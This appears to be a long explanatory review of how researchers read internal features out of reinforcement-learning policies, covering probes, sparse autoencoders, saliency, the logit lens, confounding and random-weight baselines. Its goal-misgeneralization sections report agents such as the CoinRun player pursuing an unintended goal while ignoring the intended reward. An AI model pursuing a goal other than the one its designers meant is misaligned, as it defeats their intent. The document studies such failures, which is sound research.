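# Evidence from Internal Features for Explaining Sequential Decision-Making Policies

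## What are internal features, and how are they read out of a policy?

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into a choice of action at each step of a task. A simple thermostat's policy is to heat when the temperature is below 19 degrees and stay off otherwise. The policies that play chess, move robot arms or operate a web browser for a user are mostly neural networks. Their rules come from training, which adjusts the network's weights, sometimes billions of them, until the network behaves well enough. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it, but it is hard to work out the rule from the weights. Researchers can record the numbers the network computes between observation and action, look for patterns in them, and change them while the network runs. These patterns are called internal features, and researchers hope they will explain why the policy acts as it does.

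### Policies and how training makes them

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in a state s, a full description of the situation. It takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state with some fixed probability, and a reward function returns one number that scores the immediate result. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. The state is the layout of walls, boxes, targets and player; the actions are up, down, left and right; and the reward might be a point for each box that reaches a target. Often the agent has no access to the full state and receives only partial information, called an observation, such as a robot's camera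 image. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit.

The usual symbol for a policy is π. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives the probability of each action a in state s, written π(a|s). With partial information, observations replace s. The last layer of a typical policy network produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

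Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards the later they come. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly, so that actions which led to a good return become more probable. Others learn a value Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning does this with the update

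Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves at each correction. The policy then picks the action with the highest value. Reward does all this work on the weights, during training. Nothing obliges the finished network to contain a quantity that stands for reward, or for the goal its designers had in mind.

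Some agents also have a planner that engineers built. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model of its environment and uses tree search to try out sequences of moves in that model before making one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with model-free agents, which have no explicit world model. It studies a Sokoban player called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network with a memory that runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. An engineer can print out MuZero's search tree, but DRC doesn't have one, so any evidence that it looks ahead has to come from inside the network.

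Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the engine combines a network with a tree search, and that training teaches the network's policy output to match how often the search visited each move. The network also plays well with the search switched off, but a finding about the network alone may not carry over to the full engine.

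### Units, channels and directions

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes between its input and its output. Each position that holds one such number is called a unit, or neuron. In networks for images and boards, the numbers often form a stack of grids called channels, and the network computes each channel by applying the same small filter at every location. Each layer of the DRC agent has 32 channels over the 8×8 Sokoban board, so every square has its own list of 32 numbers per layer. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, keep one list for each token, which is usually a word or part of one. In Leela, a token is a square of the board. In the robot policies that *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) examines, a token can also be a patch of the camera image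 or a part of the coming movement.

Let h be one such list of d numbers. A direction is another list of d numbers, w, and the sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … measures how strongly h points along w. A single unit is the special case where one entry of w is 1 and the rest are 0.

A feature is an internal pattern (a unit, a channel or a direction) that someone proposes as one meaningful quantity, such as "the gripper is closed". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, defines a feature more strictly, as something that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour that goes with it. The looser definition is safer when that causal effect is in dispute.

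Researchers look for directions rather than reading individual units because a unit often mixes several quantities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies in a small network. If most features are absent most of the time, a network can represent more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. The toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the important features.

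Two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is on, h = (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. When the first two features are both on, h = (0.5, 0.87), the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features are reconstructed at half strength. This error is tolerable if the two features are rarely on together. The first unit's value rises with the first feature and falls with the other two, so no single feature describes it.

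Superposition is still a hypothesis for large networks, as Barez and colleagues stress, and units can come to mix features even when a network has more units than it needs. Mixing is also not universal. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the individual neurons in one type of language-model layer give as sparse a description as the learned directions that researchers had turned to instead. The choice between reading units and reading directions seems to depend on the network, and perhaps on the layer.

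### Saliency maps: which inputs matter

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that affect the action. The simplest version takes the derivative of an action's score with respect to every pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps poor for agents that play Atari video games, partly because a derivative can point towards changes that no real screen would contain. So they blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how far the action scores moved:

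S(i,j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the screen, I′ is the same screen with the blur centred on pixel (i,j), and π(·) is the list of logits. Repeating this across the screen gives a heat map.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching the games, they thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the saliency maps showed that while the ball approached, blurring anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, had little effect on the agent's action. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that worked because the game was fully predictable. That is plausible, but the maps don't establish it, because the blur changed only the current frame and the network may already have had the ball's path in memory.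 A saliency map also doesn't show what the network computes from the parts of the screen it highlights.

### Linear probes: is a known fact in there?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded activations to predict a fact for which they have labels. For each possible answer k a linear probe has its own direction wₖ and computes a score

lₖ = wₖ·h

A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the network's activations (usually plus a constant) and outputs the answer with the highest score. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network at many places without changing it.

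Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it: up, down, left, right, or never. They labelled the squares after each episode ended, using the moves the player had made. The probe took 32 numbers per square from the network and had five possible outputs, so it had only 160 weights and little capacity to compute the answer itself. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board to measure how well it could predict the direction without the network's activations.

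No layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked, as Alain and Bengio point out using a theorem from information theory. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% on the pixels to 31% near the output. The later layers changed the format of information already in the pixels, so that a simple weighted sum could identify the object more often. A successful linear probe therefore shows that a fact is present in an easily accessible form, but a failed one doesn't rule out that the fact is present in a harder form.

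### Sparse autoencoders: features without labels

Probes can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The version that Ahmed and colleagues fit to robot policies has the standard form:

- encoder: f(h) = ReLU(W h + b)
- decoder: ĥ = c + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ
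- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

Each uᵢ is a direction of length one, and c is a constant list of numbers. The strength αᵢ of feature i is entry i of the code f(h) times a fixed scale. There are more directions (m) than units (d), so quantities that overlap in the units may get separate directions. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features on.

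The penalty uses the sum of feature strengths because the more natural choice, the number of active features, has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. Barez and colleagues discuss the problems this substitution causes. If the directions didn't have a fixed length, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to compensate. Even with the fixed length, the strengths tend to be too low when a feature is plainly present.

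The autoencoder returns a short list of active features for each activation. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an invented code of six numbers, (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5), for a moment when a robot arm is coming down towards a bowl. The three active features are named "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is at zero, so on this reading the gripper is about to close too soon. A person or a fixed rule, not the autoencoder, names the features. The person looks for what is common to the moments when a feature is most active, and the rule matches the feature's activity against recorded facts.

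A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the features are closely related to the action. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of agents for the puzzle Game of Hidden Rules, therefore adds a third term to the loss, the error in predicting the agent's action logits from the code. The features then keep more information relevant to behaviour, but the added term also partly builds in a correlation between feature and action. A policy may also lack clean features, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming them in robot policies that take camera images and written instructions.

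### Decoding a layer through the output head

The remaining method borrows the network's own last step. In a transformer each layer adds its result to a running total, so a half-finished total is in roughly the same format as the final one. The logit lens feeds the activation h of an intermediate layer straight into the matrix U that normally turns the last layer's activation into output scores:

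scores = U h

For a language model, this gives the words that would come out if computation stopped at that layer. The plain lens can fail when a layer's format differs too much from the final layer's. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, on one model with 2.7 billion weights, the plain lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens addresses this with a learned correction for each layer, scores = U(A h + c), fitted so that the result resembles the final output. Because of this fitting, it can hide intermediate steps that differ from the final answer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, multiplies h by the average derivative of the final activation with respect to h to estimate which outputs the activation tends to promote.

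Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to Leela. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations of all 64 squares through the policy head, which gave a full set of move probabilities. They then had the layers play one another. On the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, the input encoding scored 351, layer 5 scored 993, layer 10 scored 1,082, and the complete network scored 2,268. In one puzzle with a forced mate in two, the preferred move changed from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. At the output, it was the winning knight sacrifice.

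A robot policy outputs movements, which have no readable vocabulary, so a half-decoded movement is harder to check by eye than a chess move or a word.

### From reading to intervening

Intervention means changing the activations while the policy runs, for instance by replacing them with those from another input (patching), adding a direction (steering) or removing a feature (ablation). If the action changes as you would expect from the feature's name, that is evidence that the policy depends on the feature.

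The methods arrived in roughly this order. Studies of game-playing networks in 2015 and 2016 relied on two-dimensional maps of the activations and on derivative-based saliency. The blurring method for Atari agents followed and appeared at a major conference in 2018. Probes came from research on image classifiers and language models, where they found many facts present in activations between 2016 and 2019. Critics replied that a network may not use the information a probe finds, and researchers began to erase or swap that information and watch the output. Jenner and colleagues combined patching and probes on Leela in 2024, and Bush and colleagues combined probes with interventions on the Sokoban agent a year later. Learned feature sets came separately from neuroscience and signal processing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied them to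 language models. By mid-2024 they worked on models with billions of weights, and in 2026 several groups fitted them to robot policies.

### Encodes, uses, pursues

Claims about features come in three strengths, and much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

A network **encodes** information if someone can read it out of the network's activations. Tree rings encode rainfall in this sense, because a forester can tell wet years from dry ones by looking at a stump, whether or not the rings affected how the tree grew.

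A policy **uses** something if the policy's action depends on it. For example, a thermostat uses its sensor reading. If someone warms the sensor with a hand, the heating goes off, however cold the room is.

A policy **pursues** something if it acts to bring that thing about. For example, a commuter whose train is cancelled still tries to reach the same destination by taking the bus, or by sharing a taxi if the bus is full.

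Each stronger claim about a feature needs further evidence. A successful probe supports only the claim that the policy encodes a property, because activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing cannot support. Showing use requires an intervention, but that still doesn't show what the policy uses the property for. A robot can use a bowl's position to pick the bowl up or to avoid it, and the feature would pass the same test in both cases. To show that the robot pursues "bowl on the plate", one would have to change the circumstances, say by moving the plate or blocking the usual path, and find that its actions still tend towards that result.

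## What can internal features reveal that behaviour does not?

An agent might learn to run through mazes to a piece of cheese that is in the top-right corner of every training maze. Two reward functions, one that rewards reaching the cheese and one that rewards reaching the corner, fit this training equally well. Every path through every training maze earns the same under both, so no number of these training episodes can distinguish them. They give different rewards only when someone moves the cheese, but saying that the agent goes to the corner for the cheese is also a claim about what it would do in that case. In this sense behaviour underdetermines its explanation, because the same actions fit several accounts of why the policy takes them.

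### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the agent with the cheese in the corner, then placed the cheese at random, and the agent ran to the corner and ignored the cheese. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that got stuck or wandered about would show a failure of capability instead.

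The best-known case from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Training on varied levels hadn't prevented this, because the coin was at the end of every level. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

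Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so "it just runs right" is a little too simple.

In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. When Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in a simplified 5×5 maze. The reward never specified whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which the designer meant.

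The CoinRun agent's behaviour was consistent with two goals, "move right" and "reach the end wall". To distinguish them, researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times. The network also has a critic, an output that estimates the expected return and shares its image-processing layers with the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so anyone who inferred the goal from it would have expected the agent to stop there. An internal quantity can therefore also mislead, even when its name suggests that it reveals the goal.

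### Preferences or mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if, in every state s,

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a

where Q is the expected return under R when the agent follows π afterwards. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. R = 0 always does, because every policy is optimal if nothing pays.

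Some of this ambiguity is harmless; for example, doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment. The difference between "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" does matter, but behaviour in new mazes can distinguish them.

More mazes don't help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Real agents make mistakes, so they describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy: p(R) = π. The same π then has several descriptions:

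- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for every action that π takes
- a planner that gets everything backwards, with a reward of −1 for the same actions
- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero

All of these descriptions give the same action in every possible state. Choosing the simplest description doesn't make the inference valid, because these degenerate ones are about as simple as any. The inference also needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

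The CoinRun agent may seek the end of the level, or it may seek coins and fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. Internal features could help distinguish these explanations. If the network had a clear signal for a coin in mid-level, but its actions didn't depend on that signal, the second explanation would be much less plausible. This inference assumes that having the signal amounts to recognising a coin. Researchers have since looked for a similar signal for cheese in a maze network.

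### What a complete record of behaviour would leave out

This argument is easy to overstate. If two networks give the same action probabilities on every possible input, their internal differences cannot affect how they act (for a network with memory, an input is the whole history of observations). In the cheese maze, the quickest way to tell the two goals apart is also to test behaviour, by moving the cheese and observing where the network goes.

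But nobody has a complete record of a policy's behaviour. The number of possible 128-by-128-pixel colour images has more than 118,000 digits, so testers have to choose which situations to try. A designer who put the cheese in the corner without thinking about it may not think of moving it. In practice, finding a feature that tracks the corner and ignores the cheese would suggest testing the policy with the cheese elsewhere. Activations also show intermediate steps, such as the moves that rank highest in Leela's earlier layers, and these may matter when the usual route is blocked. And a change inside the network may come before a change in behaviour, which would give an earlier warning.

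Even a complete record of behaviour has one gap, because it covers the network only as it stands. Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training or to direct changes to their activations.

### How far one can get without looking inside

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the choices of a sufficiently general agent are enough to recover a model of its environment. The agent in their theorem receives a goal as part of its input, either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. It counts as competent if its chance of success at every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

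The recovery works like a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a self-closing door with unknown probability P. Let the agent choose between two goals: press n times and see the door open at most k times, or press n times and see it open more than k times. If the two goals begin with different actions, the agent's first action shows which it has chosen, and a competent agent will choose the likelier one. As k rises from zero, the choice switches near k = Pn, which gives an estimate P̂. Its error satisfies

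|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.1 at n = 51 for an optimal agent (δ = 0) and at n = 101 for an agent with δ = 0.5. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals, although every agent failed completely at some goals.

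The original theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and provably nothing can be inferred about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. The theorem also requires a fully observed environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this requirement.

This result shows that behaviour can reveal a lot, but it doesn't solve the cheese problem. The method infers the environment from the policy and a known goal, and in the maze the goal is what we don't know. Richens and colleagues also point out that the result shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the policy uses one to plan. A probe may still find knowledge that their method misses, for instance in an agent that has learned how its world works but plans badly.

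Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use the goals an agent trained on to predict what it will seek, without reading any activations. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a second object. They next put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. One score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held out from the fit.

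The model gives each colour and shape a value and adds these values to score an object. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal's score reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 4 and all features learn equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives red 2 and diamond 2. If the second goal is a red cross, red already supplies 2 of the 4, so red and cross gain only 1 each. Cross ends at 1 instead of the 2 it would have reached if trained from scratch, and diamond stays at 2. In the real agents, early goals also persisted, and a feature that already had a high value limited how much value new features gained.

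The full model also lets some features have more weight than others and affect one another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and it predicted better than a version that considered only the last goal. When fitted only to agents with one training goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture order properly. The method also requires a known training history and many similar agents to fit, and Brown and Young used only one network design and ran training once for each sequence of goals.

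Watching an agent reveals more when its behaviour is richer. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid in which an agent sees only the 9×11 cells around it and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Using methods from the study of animals, they found patterns that the reward curves did not show. Agents first made widening loops around the starting point and later went more directly between food patches they had already found. They were also more likely to return to patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators.

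The evidence that these agents plan came from inside the network, where a linear decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory state, a list of 512 numbers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) accept that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish an agent that plans its route from one that decides step by step or follows a simple heuristic.

The decoder doesn't clearly distinguish an agent that has chosen a destination from one that moves by habit either. Its baseline was the agent's average displacement. A better comparison would be a decoder given the agent's current position and recent path, because an agent with regular habits is predictable whether or not it has chosen a destination. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained the network to output its current position, and without that training the decoder did no better than chance. So the result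 shows that the memory encodes information about future positions, but showing that the agent uses this information to plan would require interventions like those researchers have tried on Sokoban agents.

### Changes inside while the policy stands still

In a small enough environment, researchers can compute the policy in every state and then ask what internal features reveal beyond it. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) did this for a mouse on an 11×11 grid. The cheese was at a random location in 60% of training episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

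In physics, a susceptibility measures how a system responds to a perturbation, such as how a material's magnetisation changes in an external magnetic field (*Patterning*, 2026). *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models. For the mouse, the perturbation makes one starting position slightly more common, and the response is the change in the effective complexity of one part of the network, which is roughly how precisely the task determines that part's weights.

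To estimate it, Elliott and colleagues sample many weight settings w near the trained weights w*, favouring those with low regret. The regret G(w) is how far the expected return falls short of the best possible. For a part C of the network and a starting position s, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[ G(w) − G(w*), Gₛ(w) − G(w) ]

where Gₛ is the regret when every episode starts from s, and the first difference counts only changes to the weights in C. A positive value means that more episodes from s would make C more complex. The method therefore examines the weights around a solution and doesn't read activations.

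Training went through three phases, all visible in the policy. First the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of what it saw. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The group's earlier paper, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), had shown regret falling in steps as complexity rose. The susceptibilities revealed additional structure within the phases.

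In the blind first phase, susceptibilities already separated the positions where the mouse could reach the cheese by moving up and left from those where it could not. Elliott and colleagues call this a latent geometric "understanding". That term seems too strong, because susceptibilities depend on regret, and small changes in the weights barely affect regret where the mouse has almost no chance of a reward.

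In a smaller group of positions, the mouse starts on the top row with the cheese just below the corner, or on the left wall with the cheese just to the right of the corner, so the blind policy ends one step from the cheese. The susceptibilities of these positions stood out even though the policy behaved the same way in them as in other positions. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, the share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91% to 67%. Removing a mirror-image set left it at 89%. The susceptibilities had therefore identified positions that mattered for a later change in behaviour.

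In the third phase the policy hardly changed, but the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average and the estimated complexity fell. At the start of the phase, the positions that the corner-seeking policy had already solved formed a separate cluster, as if the network still handled them by a simpler routine. In agents trained only with randomly placed cheese, the susceptibilities also tended to set one or two directions apart. Elliott and colleagues tested this difference by steering the agents with the change in activations that came from moving the cheese to the mouse's other side. In 76% of 79 runs, turning the mouse away from the cheese took a stronger push at the last hidden layer in the directions that the susceptibilities had singled out. The difference didn't show in the agents' behaviour, because the policy was equally good in all directions.

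The nature of the difference is unclear. By the end of training, the susceptibilities singled out directions in only 2 of 97 runs, but the difference in resistance to steering remained. Some agents skipped the corner-seeking phase, and in them the directions it would have favoured were even harder to steer, the opposite of what we would expect from an inherited routine.

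## When does a correlation between a feature and an action count as evidence?

Suppose that a researcher records 1,000 frames of an agent that runs towards a coin. The coin is on the left in 500 frames and on the right in the other 500. One feature in the network fires (has a value above zero) in 90% of the frames with the coin on the left and in 10% of those with the coin on the right. The agent also goes left in 90% and 10% of them. Once we know the coin's side, whether the feature fires tells us nothing more about where the agent goes. The counts are then:

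| | Fires, agent goes left | Fires, agent goes right | Silent, agent goes left | Silent, agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the left | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Coin on the right | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| All frames | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

Over all the frames, the agent goes left 82% of the time when the feature fires and 18% of the time when it doesn't. This difference doesn't show that the feature makes the agent go left, because it disappears when the coin's side is held fixed. With the coin on the left, the agent goes left in 405 of the 450 frames where the feature fires and in 45 of the 50 where it doesn't, which is 90% in both cases. With the coin on the right, both figures are 10%. The coin's side is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither affects the other. Confounders are normal in a policy network because everything the network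 computes, including the action, depends on the observation.

### Why sequential data are especially misleading

Some features correlate with the action because they repeat it. The last layers of a policy must contain the chosen action in some form, since the network computes its output from them. If the score for "left" is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, the weights define a direction in that layer that correlates perfectly with the score across frames. This direction gives no reason for the decision, even though it would look like an excellent feature if judged by correlation alone.

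Consecutive frames are also near-copies of each other, so 1,000 frames contain much less information than 1,000 separate observations. A standard formula for clustered data gives the effective sample size as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per episode, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same episode. For ten episodes of 100 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 20. If the coin stays on one side for a whole episode, ρ is 1 for the coin's side, and the sample is just the ten episodes.

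A policy's actions also affect which states it visits, so a feature can correlate with an action because earlier actions led to the states that activate the feature. For example, an agent that prefers the left corridor of a maze spends most of its time there, so a feature that responds to the colour of that corridor's walls will correlate with whatever the agent does in it.

Finally, some features will correlate with an action by chance. A sparse autoencoder with 2,000 features and a game with nine actions give 18,000 pairs to test. At the usual 5% significance level, about 900 of them would pass even if no feature were related to any action. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests removes most of these chance correlations. It does not correct for confounding, because the coin feature would pass any threshold with enough episodes.

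### Why conditioning has a limit

Comparing only frames with the same coin position is a form of conditioning. If the coin's side were the only common cause, conditioning would even predict what happens when someone sets the feature by hand. Write do(f) for setting the feature to the value f, as opposed to observing that value, and s for the coin's side. Then

P(left | do(f)) = Σₛ P(left | f, s) P(s)

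This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both values of the feature, so switching the feature on or off should have no effect.

A real frame contains much more than a coin, and any of it could be a common cause of the feature's value and the action. Holding more of the frame constant rules out more of these causes. But in a deterministic network without memory, the full observation determines both the feature's value and the action scores, so holding the whole frame constant leaves no variation in the feature to compare. An agent that samples its action from its action probabilities may act differently on a second run, but the feature's value will be the same.

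If the feature had fired in every frame with the coin on the left and in no others, we would have no frames with the coin on the left where the feature did not fire to use for comparison. The difficulty begins well before the match is perfect, because the more closely the feature tracks the coin's side, the less we can learn about the feature's effects by holding that side constant.

Two networks could both have this perfect feature even if only one uses it to choose moves. The later layers of the first compute the move from the feature, while those of the second compute it from different units that encode the coin's position. Both networks can have the same feature value and take the same action on every possible input, so no record of observations, features and actions, however long, could distinguish them. Telling them apart would require tracing the connections or changing the feature.

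Observation can still rule out hypotheses, because a feature that has no relation to the action under any conditions is unlikely to be an important cause of it. Checking for such a relation takes little effort.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, so it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with BERT, a language model, using random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

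Correcting for multiple tests removes that result, but other false findings remain. The same paper trained linear probes on the trained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. Random weights still give each word its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence carries information about which words it contains, and the probe can learn which words are positive.

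On a second task, predicting a word's part of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. On a third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of place names from the activations of Pythia, a small language model. The model's input vectors for the words already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing those vectors through layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38%, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. So training had added some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

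The test behind these comparisons is simple. If B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has found any relation, and randomising a single layer tests that layer's contribution.

An observation baseline trains the same probe on the raw input to check whether it can read the fact without any network. An untrained network is often a stricter comparison for a linear probe, because even random layers mix the pixels in ways that make some facts easier to read out. An untrained policy acts differently from a trained one and therefore sees different states, so both should receive the same recorded observations.

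Neuroscience has a closely related case. Researchers have named some cells in rat brains after what the cells respond to: place cells fire at particular locations, head-direction cells when the animal faces a certain way, and border cells near walls. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for such cells in networks that had learned only to recognise objects in photographs. They showed the networks views of a virtual laboratory in 24 directions from each of 289 positions.

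Luo and colleagues fitted linear decoders to the activations at 30% of the positions. At the other positions, the decoders could estimate location, heading and distance to the nearest wall with errors far below chance. Many units met published criteria for place, head-direction or border cells. Networks with random weights also contained such units, and the same variables could be decoded from their activations, though in VGG-16, the main network, decoding was less accurate than after training. When Luo and colleagues removed the units that looked most spatial and refitted the decoders, accuracy hardly changed, and the result was similar when they removed random units.

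Luo and colleagues concluded that such cell types may be an inevitable by-product of any complex network and have no special role in spatial cognition. Reviewers for the journal eLife thought this went too far. They noted that the walls of the virtual room had distinctive markings, whereas many cells in rats keep their spatial responses in the dark. One also objected that decoding a position is not the same as navigating, and that it isn't enough to show that a control exists without checking whether real brain cells do better than it. Luo and colleagues replied that they had offered a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. The reviewer's standard seems right for policies. Place-like units in a maze network are evidence that it learned to map the maze if they are more common or more precise than in an untrained copy given the same views.

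### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe with many weights can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger by giving probes a task with arbitrary answers. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random label for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined

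selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have memorised nearly everything, which its accuracy on the real task alone would not reveal. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

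Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from representing word identity more directly, which helps a probe to memorise. To apply the method to a policy, one could give every square of a maze an arbitrary label and test how well the same probe learns the labels.

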